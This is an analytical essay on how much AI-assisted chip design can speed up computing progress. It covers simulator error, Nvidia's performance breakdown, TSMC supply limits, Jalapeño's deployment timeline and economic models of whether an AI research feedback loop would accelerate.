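A joint search depends on simulators most when the design is new, which is also when they are least reliable. Engineers normally correct a simulator by comparing it with an existing design. Cui and colleagues had agents correct gem5, a widely used simulator, in this way by adjusting it to match BOOM's RTL. For a new kind of chip, there is nothing to compare the simulator with until somebody has written the RTL.

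Google has this problem too. Kushnir and colleagues report that a candidate chip's predicted advantage over its predecessor can change by tens of percent when engineers update their assumptions each quarter. Coco's comparisons can help architects notice when one system beats another only because of an assumption in the simulator.

Searching through more designs makes such errors more dangerous, because the top-scoring design may be one whose speed the simulator overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally fast, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10%. The best-looking design will appear about 32% faster than it really is. Agents can reduce this risk by writing RTL for the most promising designs and testing them on FPGAs. The faster they can do this, the less the search has to rely on a simulator.

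Google hopes Coco will halve the time its architects need to run simulations and understand the results, and that its language model will eventually explore new architectures by itself. For now, the architects choose the design. Companies commit billions of dollars to each new generation of data-centre accelerators years before anyone can use the chips to check whether the simulators were right.

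## How much of the gain in computing comes from design rather than manufacturing?

Even perfect simulators would help only with the parts of a chip that designers control. A new accelerator can outperform its predecessor for at least five reasons. The factory may offer smaller transistors, which use less energy. Architects may arrange the computing units better. The chip may use numbers with fewer bits, which take less space to store and less work to multiply. Memory makers may supply faster memory, and packaging engineers may join several pieces of silicon to work as one chip.

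AI design tools can improve the architecture and the circuits that handle short numbers. A program like AlphaChip does less because it starts from a finished architecture. None of these tools makes transistors smaller or memory chips faster, and such improvements can bring large gains. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia planned to give its Rubin GPU 20.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, up from 8 in the earlier B300, mostly by adopting a new kind of memory with connections twice as wide.

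### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

The best-known breakdown comes from Nvidia's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the H100 of about ten years later. For running neural networks, the K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 can do 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which does 20,000 trillion.

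| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can engineers use it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | Two more halvings would leave one bit |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Hardly, since little overhead is left |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, with each new process |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | Only if models work with more zeros |
| A second piece of silicon | – | 2 | Yes, but each piece costs money |
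| All factors multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 | |

The products are close to the actual ratios of about 1,015 and 5,080. A 4,800-fold gain is a little over 12 doublings. Shorter numbers account for five of them, complex instructions for between three and four, and the manufacturing process for fewer than two.

Shorter numbers help so much because halving the length of both numbers in a multiplication cuts the work to a quarter. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, compared this to long multiplication, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. The K20X used 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing, whereas the B200 can use 4-bit ones.

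The last halving, from 8 bits to 4, was the hardest. The Next Platform reports that a model's accuracy drops sharply if engineers simply make the switch. Nvidia's researchers avoided this by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor and cutting off rare extreme values, so that the 16 values that 4 bits can represent cover the range where most numbers lie. According to Dally, cutting off the extremes makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. The scale factor adds half a bit per number.

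Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip spends preparing to do arithmetic. Fetching and decoding one instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiplication and addition takes 1.5. Early GPUs spent 20 times as much energy on this overhead as on arithmetic. In 2017, Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices and does 128 operations at once. Dally says the overhead is now about 11% of the energy used for arithmetic. Eliminating it would let a chip do only 11% more arithmetic with the same energy, so nobody can repeat the 12.5-fold gain.

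The other design factors deserve less credit than the table gives them. Patel and colleagues say no one uses the feature for skipping zeros, and without it the gain to the B200 falls to 2,400. The B200's second piece of silicon, or die, makes the product faster but doesn't improve the silicon itself, and Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated" there.

Dally found only a threefold improvement, although the process names went from 28 nanometres to 4, which would suggest a sevenfold one. He called the names "a little bit made up" and noted that wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Over 12 years, a threefold gain is a little under 10% a year.

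Dally's list doesn't include better layouts or smaller circuits, which are what AlphaChip and Nvidia's AI-designed adders improve. Gains from these may be included in the other factors, but they can't be large compared with a factor of 32. Design software still matters to everything on the list, because no team could lay out such a chip by hand. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years even with today's tools.

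### The accelerator wall

An earlier study gave manufacturing far more of the credit. In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how fast a chip ought to be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock rate and power. They then divided the improvement in real chips by the improvement that this model predicted:

gain from design = total gain / gain expected from better transistors

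A result of 1 means the newer chip is faster only because it has better or more transistors. A result below 1 means it uses its transistors less effectively than the older chip did.

| Chips | Total gain | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, per unit of area | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video decoders | 64 | Under 1 for the fastest chips |
| GPUs, frame rates in games | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| FPGAs running an image-recognition network | 24 | Up to 6 |

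For Bitcoin miners, better transistors accounted for a 307-fold gain. Switching from general processors to dedicated chips had brought a huge improvement, but only once, and later gains came mostly from better manufacturing. Neural networks were the exception because researchers were still finding better ways to run them, though Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as the field matured.

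"The Accelerator Wall" concluded that specialised chips would have limited room to improve once transistors stopped improving, which it assumed would happen at 5 nanometres. It projected that GPUs could then become only 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast at games, and FPGAs 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast at neural networks.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's study and Dally's breakdown seem to contradict each other, partly because they divide the credit differently. Dally credits manufacturing only with better performance per watt. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit it with fitting more transistors on a chip, which lets more computing units work at the same time. By their method, some of Nvidia's gain from matrix instructions would probably count as manufacturing, because the multipliers take up space on the chip.

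How much design can contribute also depends on the type of calculation. A Bitcoin miner has to compute one fixed function exactly, which leaves designers little to change. Computer Architecture Today describes fields like Bitcoin mining as computationally confined. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so Nvidia's designers could use less precise arithmetic.

This is why later chips went so far past the projections. The newest GPUs in the 2019 study were from Nvidia's Pascal generation. The Pascal chip in Dally's chart does 21 trillion operations per second, so the B200 is more than 900 times as fast. The comparison shows how much designers can gain when they are free to change the calculation, though it isn't a fair test of a forecast about games or FPGAs. Factories also moved past 5 nanometres, and Jalapeño and Rubin are both 3-nanometre chips.

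Something like the wall does appear when the number format stays the same. The B200 does 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 4,000 trillion for the H100, but it has two dies and the H100 has one. Each B200 die is therefore only 25% faster, and some of that comes from a slightly better manufacturing process. The rest of the advertised fivefold gain comes from the second die and from using 4-bit numbers.

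The next two chips, the B300 and Rubin, gained speed in different ways. Patel and colleagues explain that the B300 does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the B200 because Nvidia removed many of its 64-bit units, which are needed for scientific computing but not for AI. Nvidia can't remove the same units again. Rubin was to do more than three times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the B300, still with two large computing dies. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the 3-nanometre process, a higher power limit, probably larger grids of multipliers, and separate dies for the connections to other chips, which may free 20-30% of the main dies' area. Nobody has published how much of the gain came from each of manufacturing, power, architecture and packaging.

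### How fast are chips improving now?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200. The average therefore depends heavily on one change of generation. It also depends on prices, which include Nvidia's high profit margin. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

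Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip switches to numbers half as long and does twice as many operations per second, its score stays the same. The 49% therefore leaves out most of the benefit of shorter numbers, the biggest factor on Dally's list.

The latest comparable figure for energy efficiency is from 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* compares chips on 16-bit arithmetic, and the rate in its title would give about a 57-fold gain over 12 years. Dally reports a 1,250-fold gain over the same length of time, but his figure includes the gain from using shorter numbers. The gap is similar for speed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, or about 40-fold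 in 12 years. He credits both manufacturing and specialised design but doesn't say how much came from each.

### A gain made once and a gain made every time

Suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by 10%. If it does this once, every later chip keeps the 10% saving, but the saving doesn't grow. If the tool cuts the cost by another 10% in every chip generation, the savings compound. The table shows how much more computing a dollar buys because of the tool, on top of all other progress.

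| Generation | 10% saved once | 10% saved in every generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.69 |

When performance per dollar is growing by 49% a year, a single 10% saving is worth about three months of progress. The same saving in every generation would raise the growth rate to about 57% a year, if a generation lasts two years. That is within Epoch AI's confidence interval, so AI could already be having an effect this large without it being detectable in three years of data.

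Soon after the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip appeared in 2021, a participant in an online forum, who said he knew very little about the chip industry, guessed how much better floorplans might improve training performance per dollar. His figures were 10% in the first year, another 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, as the easy improvements ran out. If the gains kept halving, they would approach a total of about 21%, or six months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Someone who had worked in physical design replied that even a 1% gain in performance was too much to expect, though faster tools could save engineers a great deal of time.

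The forecast's shape is probably right for floorplanning, because each circuit has a best possible layout and gains shrink as programs approach it. The same applies to the 10% that AI cut from Jalapeño's matrix engine.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's advantage grew with each TPU, but each comparison is between two layouts of the same chip, so the growth isn't evidence against the forecast. If AlphaChip's wires were 3% shorter than the engineers' on one chip, 4% on the next and 6% on the third, the three savings wouldn't multiply, and the third chip's wires would be 6% shorter than they would have been without AlphaChip.

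### Could AI find new architectures?

The forecast covered one kind of tool doing one job. An AI that could invent new number formats, instructions or architectures would have many more ways to improve performance. Almost every design factor on Dally's list was a gain that engineers could make only once, but performance doubled about once a year because they kept finding new ones. *Architecture 2.0* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes the same pattern over about fifty years. When smaller transistors no longer improved performance enough, architects turned to better processor designs, then parallel computing, then specialised chips.

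In 2024, Dally estimated that better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data could make hardware another ten times as efficient. One candidate format is logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition. With four bits, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for ordinary floating-point numbers. Adding them is awkward because it involves converting them out of logarithmic form, but a chip can put off most of that conversion until it has summed thousands of products.

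More efficient arithmetic has a limited effect by itself, though. In an experimental accelerator that Nvidia's researchers built, arithmetic took 47% of the energy and moving data took the rest. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be less than twice as efficient as before.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, offers a more optimistic view of architecture, starting with a model of what smaller transistors are worth. *Defying Moore* divides a workload into arithmetic, memory traffic and delays. For a language model, these take roughly 64%, 26% and 10% of the time. Moving from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one could make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and shorten the delays by a factor of 2.6, but it does nothing for memory traffic:

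speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The transistors are about seven times as dense, but the chip is less than three times as fast. The article presents Galileo, an architecture in which small programmable cores send data to the computing units before those units request it. In the article's modelling, a 12-nanometre Galileo outperforms both Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and its 5-nanometre H100. If that held for a manufactured chip, a better architecture would improve performance more than two steps of manufacturing progress. Galileo shows that better architectures exist, but because people designed it, it isn't evidence that AI can find them.

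Nvidia's researchers used MAGNet, a program that generates accelerators from an adjustable template written by people, to design a tiny accelerator on a 5-nanometre process. They then measured the real chip. According to Dally, it did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100. The comparison overstates the small chip's advantage, because that chip used 4-bit numbers where the H100 used 8-bit ones, ran at a very low voltage and had an area of only 0.153 square millimetres.

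The AI agents behind Frostbite had more freedom. Their simulated 3.83-fold gain in work per watt is more than Dally credits to 12 years of better manufacturing. But much of it came from removing the circuits that find instructions to run in parallel, which can be done only once.

Agents probably also find less improvement where people have already searched extensively. ArchAgent gained much less on the older, heavily studied programs than on Google's workloads, even though it spent longer on the older programs.

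## How long does one turn of the loop take?

A better chip design doesn't help AI research until data centres run the chips in large numbers. For Jalapeño, getting from tape-out to that point will take about twice as long as designing the chip did.

### From a finished layout to a working chip

After tape-out, software first adjusts the mask patterns, because light blurs such small shapes. The factory then makes the masks and starts processing the wafers, discs of silicon that each hold dozens of large chips. According to Wong and colleagues, the first silicon tends to arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, somewhat sooner than the usual three to four months. A customer can save several weeks by paying for a "hot lot", a batch that gets priority. Other customers' wafers then wait longer, so a factory can't speed up everyone's chips this way.

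Each wafer goes through thousands of steps on dozens of machines. The factory builds each chip in layers, so most steps have to wait for the one before. More machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but they don't make each wafer finish much sooner.

Packaging comes next. A lithography machine can print a pattern of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, so companies that want a bigger processor have to join several dies. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, puts the dies on a shared base together with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips.

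Engineers then test the first chips, which sometimes don't start. They also run chips hotter than normal to find the ones that would fail early. This usually takes 72 to 168 hours, though chips for cars and aircraft may need up to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Most chips then need a corrected version. If only some of the wiring has to change, the company needs only a few new masks, and engineers can test the repair on an existing chip by cutting and adding wires with an ion beam. A bigger revision, such as Jalapeño's B0, usually needs a full new set of masks. An AI agent might write the correction in an afternoon, but it would still take weeks or months to produce a chip that includes it.

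### Jalapeño since tape-out

When Shan and colleagues tested Jalapeño in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had been working with real chips for only three months, so the first samples must have arrived around May, six months after tape-out.

| Date | Event | Months after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips | 6 |
| August 2026 | The revised version, B0, is in the factory | 9 |
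| End of 2026 | OpenAI's target for starting deployment | 13 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the output expected | About 24 |

*Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early September that the company had started shipping Jalapeño. These were probably early units, since Shan and colleagues had written a week earlier that OpenAI would not have anything beyond engineering samples for some time.

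OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place in 2026 and to deploy more widely in 2027, according to an Axios report cited in Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that by December, the company was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data centre that it would lease from SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company.

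That order would be small by TSMC's standards. At Jalapeño's rated power of 700 watts, 300 megawatts would run about 430,000 chips if nothing else in the building used electricity. Roughly 60 dies of its size fit on a wafer, so OpenAI would need about 7,000 wafers, plus some extra for defects. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) forecast that TSMC would reach 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, or about 6,000 a day, by early in the fourth quarter of 2026.

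So the number of wafers probably isn't the main reason the ramp lasts through 2027. OpenAI also has to wait for the revised chip, finish qualifying it, and secure packaging, memory, a share of TSMC's output, and buildings with enough power.

Nvidia got there faster with Rubin, which taped out in October 2025 and started shipping to customers ten months later. Nvidia had the advantage of long experience with suppliers and customers, so about a year from tape-out to volume production seems realistic for an established company, while a newcomer may need two.

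### What is in short supply?

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company's supply of advanced chips still fell far short of demand, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Yicai, 2026). Customers were raising their orders even as TSMC expanded, so he couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. If TSMC started building one in January 2027, the factory would reach full output between January 2030 and January 2032.

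张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC already has nearly 25 building projects under way. Its second factory in Arizona is finished and is receiving equipment, and TSMC has brought forward the start of production there to the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028. These factories will help, but chip designers have to wait for them to open.

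Packaging is scarce too. Wei said early in 2026 that demand for CoWoS was growing by about 80% a year and that TSMC was trying to triple its capacity, according to t.media. At that rate, demand would triple in less than two years. Broadcom is also short of substrates, the boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the machine, and hopes a facility in Singapore will ease the shortage in its 2027 financial year.

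A finished processor may have to wait for memory, because an accelerator like Jalapeño needs HBM in its package to work. Tan said the memory shortage could delay his customers' deployments even though Broadcom doesn't supply their memory. Late data-centre construction could also delay them. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years, but Tan warned that customers may not have deployed all 30 gigawatts by then.

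Shan and colleagues report that data centres have repeatedly waited longer for a grid connection than for either construction or hardware delivery. Some companies avoid this wait by generating their own power with gas turbines, as xAI did for its Colossus 2 data centre.

These shortages make good chip design more valuable. If TSMC can give a company only 10,000 wafers, a design that does twice as much work per wafer doubles the computing the company gets from them. If electricity is the limit, a design that does twice as much work per watt has the same effect. But production of the better design still has to wait for factory capacity, and a memory shortage can cancel the benefit if the new chip needs more memory.

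### What would faster design do to the schedule?

Suppose a company takes 24 months to design a chip and another 12 to get from tape-out to volume production. The whole turn takes 36 months. If AI cuts design to D months and changes nothing else:

speed-up = 36 / (D + 12)

The table also shows what would happen if the company could halve the time after tape-out.

| Design, months | After tape-out, months | Whole turn, months | Speed-up |
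|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 36 | 1 |
| 9 | 12 | 21 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 15 | 2.4 |

Cutting design from 24 months to the nine months OpenAI gives for Jalapeño makes the whole turn 1.7 times faster. An AI that designed the chip instantly would make it 3 times faster, and any further speedup would have to come from shortening the work after tape-out.

Faster design can speed up the loop less for a company that takes longer to reach volume. Jalapeño's schedule is roughly 12 months from architecture concept to tape-out and 24 months from tape-out to most of the output, which is also 36 months in total. Instant design would have cut that to 24 months, making the turn only 1.5 times faster.

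Shibo Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, is more optimistic. He thinks development cycles could shrink to a third of their present length, because teams now fix design problems in days instead of weeks and some are replacing slow, expensive hardware tests with smaller, cheaper ones. If he means only the time until a design is ready, his estimate is close to what OpenAI says it has achieved. If he means the whole 36-month turn, it would have to shrink to 12 months. The work after tape-out already takes that long, so the company would need instant design or a much faster way of making and testing chips.

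A turn of the loop takes slightly longer still if it includes training a new AI model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, though existing models can run on faster chips straight away.

### Fresher designs or more frequent ones?

Even if one turn takes three years, a company can release chips more often by working on several generations at once. OpenAI was already working on its second and third generations in August 2026, before it had deployed any Jalapeño chips. If a company starts a new design every year and each takes the same amount of time, it will eventually have a new chip every year, however long each one takes.

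Shorter design lets the company base each chip on more recent evidence. In the 36-month schedule, a chip that reaches volume production in January 2030 reflects what its architects knew in January 2027. If design took nine months, they could start in April 2028, with another 15 months of evidence about which models people use. The chip should suit its workload better, but the company would still release one a year.

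If nothing else changed, this would produce a one-time jump in chip quality. Epoch AI measured 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, and at that rate 15 months of progress comes to about 65%. The jump would be smaller, because some of that progress comes from manufacturing, and the best process a factory has in 2029 doesn't depend on when work on the chip's design began. After the jump, chips would improve at the old yearly rate unless the more up-to-date chips also helped to design their successors.

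With faster design, new chips could help design later ones sooner. If the company starts its first design in January 2027, that chip reaches volume production in January 2030 on the 36-month schedule, just as work begins on the fourth. If design took nine months, the first chip would reach volume production in October 2028, in time for the start of the third. If design were instant, each chip would be ready in time for the start of the next. A new chip can also help finish designs that are already under way, but their architecture may be hard to change by then.

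Faster design could also let the company release chips more often. If each design took nine months, one team could produce a chip every nine months, and the second team that the old schedule required could work on other chips. But each release needs its own masks, testing and qualification, and the designs would share the same limited supply of wafers. A company might prefer to have the spare engineers design a different kind of chip or improve the yearly one, as Intel did.

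### Old chips stay in use

A new accelerator also won't make much difference until it is a large share of the chips a company runs. Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts of chips, and a new chip does twice as much work per megawatt.

| What the company does | Total computing (before = 100) |
|---|---|
| Replaces 100 megawatts of old chips | 110 |
| Adds 100 megawatts of new chips | 120 |
| Replaces all 1,000 megawatts | 200 |
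| Adds 1,000 megawatts of new chips | 300 |

The new chip has twice the performance of the old one in every row, but total computing rises by between 10% and 200%, depending on how many chips the factories deliver and how much power the company can get. If shortages were as severe as in the first row, doubling a chip's performance through AI design would make little difference to the company's researchers.

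Replacing old chips doesn't need new power, but it means giving up hardware that still works and buying more of the new chips, which are scarce. OpenAI plans to keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and others alongside Jalapeño, so its computing will improve gradually even if Jalapeño performs as well as the company hopes.

Fast growth shortens this delay. A company that doubles its power capacity in a year and fills the new half with better chips reaches the last row within that year. The loop would therefore turn faster during a building boom, though the boom would need funding.

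### Can AI shorten the work after tape-out?

Some of this work is thinking and programming, which AI can already speed up. OpenAI says its models helped design Jalapeño and get it running. Shan and colleagues saw the team go from running a model across 8 chips to running one across 32 in eight days. Such work can also overlap with fabrication, because programmers can write firmware and test it on emulators before the first chips arrive.

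Preparing the masks is also mostly computing. Software calculates how light will distort each pattern and how to change the mask to compensate, so better algorithms or faster chips could shorten this step. That would save time only once per set of masks, before the wafers begin weeks of processing in the factory.

AI has less influence on how long a wafer spends in the fab. SemiWiki reports that TSMC uses AI to schedule work, get more out of its equipment and tune its processes, which increases output and shortens production time. Better scheduling can reduce the time wafers spend waiting between machines, but chemistry and physics set a minimum time for the processing itself. SemiWiki gives no figure for how many days TSMC has saved.

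The extra output from better scheduling and tuning may matter more than the days saved. If output rose by 5% (an invented figure), TSMC would make 9,000 more 3-nanometre wafers a month. That increase could come long before a new factory opened, and every customer would benefit, whether or not AI had designed their chips.

AI can also help develop new manufacturing processes. An early test of this is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* by researchers at Lam Research, which makes etching equipment. Etching removes material from a wafer to leave the right shapes, and engineers have to find machine settings that produce them. Each experiment costs money, so the researchers simulated an etching process and compared how much people and algorithms spent to reach the target.

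The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Engineers did better at the start, when the settings were far from right, but algorithms were much cheaper close to the target. Letting experts begin and an algorithm finish worked best, halving the cost compared with using experts alone.

The researchers simulated a single step and measured cost rather than time. The algorithms also had much less information about etching than the engineers did. A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about etching and might do better at the start, but this would need to be tested.

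Engineers can already do part of this research in software. Wong and colleagues describe programs that simulate each manufacturing step and then calculate how the resulting transistor would behave, so a company can reject poor ideas before paying for wafers. AI could use such programs to search through many more ideas, but somebody would still have to make and measure the most promising ones, as with chips that an AI designs in a simulator.

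Each of those experiments takes time in a factory, which helps to explain why a new process takes years to develop. Intel gave its first customers an early design kit for its 18A process in September 2022 and launched its own processors on it in January 2026, 40 months later. TSMC expects trial production on its A14 process in 2027 and volume production in 2028. If AI brought A14's successor forward by a year, designers would get better transistors a year earlier, but each new chip would still spend months in the factory.

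## Would the loop speed up once AI did the research?

Improvements tend to get harder to find, so even with shorter turns, the loop would reinforce itself only if each generation of chips added enough research to make up for the added difficulty.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have kept slowing.

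The need for more researchers would be less of a problem for the loop if the researchers were AIs, because better chips can run more of them for the same money. From 1971 to 2014, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in step with the transistor count, there would have been about two million times as many of them by the end, when 18 times as many were enough.

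Dividing 21 by four gives returns to research, r, of about 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use r to test whether a loop would speed up. In their example, 200 units of past research yield 20 units of output, and 2 of those go back into research, which therefore grows by 1%. Once the research total reaches 400, growing by another 1% takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep the same pace. If r is above 1, output has more than doubled by then and progress accelerates, while if r is below 1, progress slows down.

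The table shows how this applies to chips if AI does all the research, the amount of research each year depends on how good the chips are at the start of that year, and chips improve by 41% in the first year.

| r | Chip quality after 1 year (start = 1) | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 40 |
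| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 10 | 3,200 |

The four cases look almost the same for the first two years, so someone measuring progress early on would have trouble telling whether the loop was about to speed up or fade.

This kind of argument was applied to chips long before anyone had estimated r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AI did the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computing speed would double the researchers' speed and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that speed would also become infinite in a finite time if it grew with the square of the number of generations rather than exponentially.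 Neither expected real machines to become infinitely fast, but a model like this can still describe the years before it breaks down.

### Three loops and a rough estimate

Better chips are only one way for AI to improve itself. Forethought distinguishes three loops and estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI would do | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room to improve, orders of magnitude |
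|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Find better algorithms, training data and ways to use a model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots, down to mining the raw materials | About 80% | About 5 on Earth |

The odds apply once AI has taken over all the work in a loop, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation. Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough research note and say the 65% is "very roughly" right.

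Their estimate for chip technology starts with an r of about 5, based on the historical relationship between all spending on hardware research and the amount of computing a dollar buys. AI can replace researchers' thinking but not their laboratories. The estimate assumes thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, which reduces r to 3. Better chips can also train more capable models, so doubling chip quality more than doubles the amount of useful research, and they raise r to 6 to account for this. Easy improvements will run out, so they lower it to perhaps 4. They take off a little more because some experts think today's kind of chip is nearing its limits, and conclude that r is still comfortably above 1.

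Only the starting point comes from data, and the other steps are judgements. But the conclusion doesn't depend on all of them. Without the doubling for more capable models, the same steps would still give an r of 2. Returns would have to fall to less than a third of their historical level before r dropped below 1.

The evidence on software is weaker. Estimates of r for older kinds of program range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem solvers, and Davidson and colleagues settle on about 1. For chip production, they reason that doubling the number of robots could double the number of new robots built, so r would be at least 1 unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

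The loops also reinforce one another, because AI researchers benefit from both better software and better chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore add the r values together. They estimate the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and about 90% for all three.

### How 20% could be enough

AI will probably take over research gradually, so it matters how much it has to do before progress accelerates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, address this with a model of an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. They find that growth accelerates if:

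f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f_Y | Share of the work of producing ordinary goods and services that AI does |
| f_S, f_H, f_A | Share of the research that AI does in software, in hardware and in the rest of the economy |
| β_S, β_H, β_A | How quickly ideas get harder to find in each of those fields |
| α | Share of output that comes from ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines |

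β is the inverse of r. If β is 0.2, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%, each time quality doubles, or progress will slow down.

A short derivation shows where the terms come from. The amount of AI labour, E, depends on the quality of the software, S, the quality of the hardware, H, and the money invested in chips, which grows along with total output, Y. Multiplying these together gives E, so their growth rates add up:

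growth of E = growth of S + growth of H + growth of Y

Suppose the number of human researchers stays fixed. If AI does a share f_H of hardware research, 1% more AI labour adds f_H% to the research effort. Effort has to grow β_H times as fast as quality, so in the long run:

growth of H = (f_H/β_H) × growth of E

The same reasoning gives f_S/β_S for software. Output grows when AI does more of the ordinary work, which gives f_Y, and when research makes the whole economy more productive, which gives f_A/β_A. Dividing by 1−α accounts for the extra buildings and machines that a richer economy can afford. Together, these terms imply that the growth of E equals the growth of E multiplied by the sum on the left of the condition. Growth sustains itself if the sum is exactly 1, and every increase in AI labour leads to a larger one if the sum is more than 1.

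With β_H at 0.2, the hardware term reaches 1 when AI does 20% of hardware research. Each doubling of chip quality then doubles the AI labour, which raises total research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%, just enough to offset the growing difficulty.

If β_S is 1, software alone reaches the threshold of 1 only when AI does all the software research. But if AI did 17% of the research in both software and hardware, the sum would be 0.17/1 + 0.17/0.2, or 1.02, with five-sixths of it coming from hardware.

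Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated what happens when AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. In their simulation, output goes to infinity within six years. Software research contributes 1 to the sum, which alone would give steady growth. Having AI do 5% of hardware research adds 0.25, which on these assumptions is enough to make growth accelerate.

### Crossing the line slowly

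Reaching 20% would not by itself cause a sudden change. The condition shows whether progress will eventually accelerate, but not when. The next table shows how long chip quality takes to double after chips have become 1,000 times better. It uses the hardware term alone, keeps the number of human researchers fixed, and starts with quality doubling every two years.

| Share of hardware research that AI does | Time to double chip quality |
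|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 20% | 2 years |
| 21% | 22 months |
| 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | 3 days |

At 21%, progress is technically accelerating, but making chips 1,000 times better would take nearly 20 years, and doublings would by then come only two months sooner. A share of 10% falls short of the line but is still worth having, because without it each doubling would take twice as long. The three-day figure at the bottom is impossible, since a factory needs months to make a chip.

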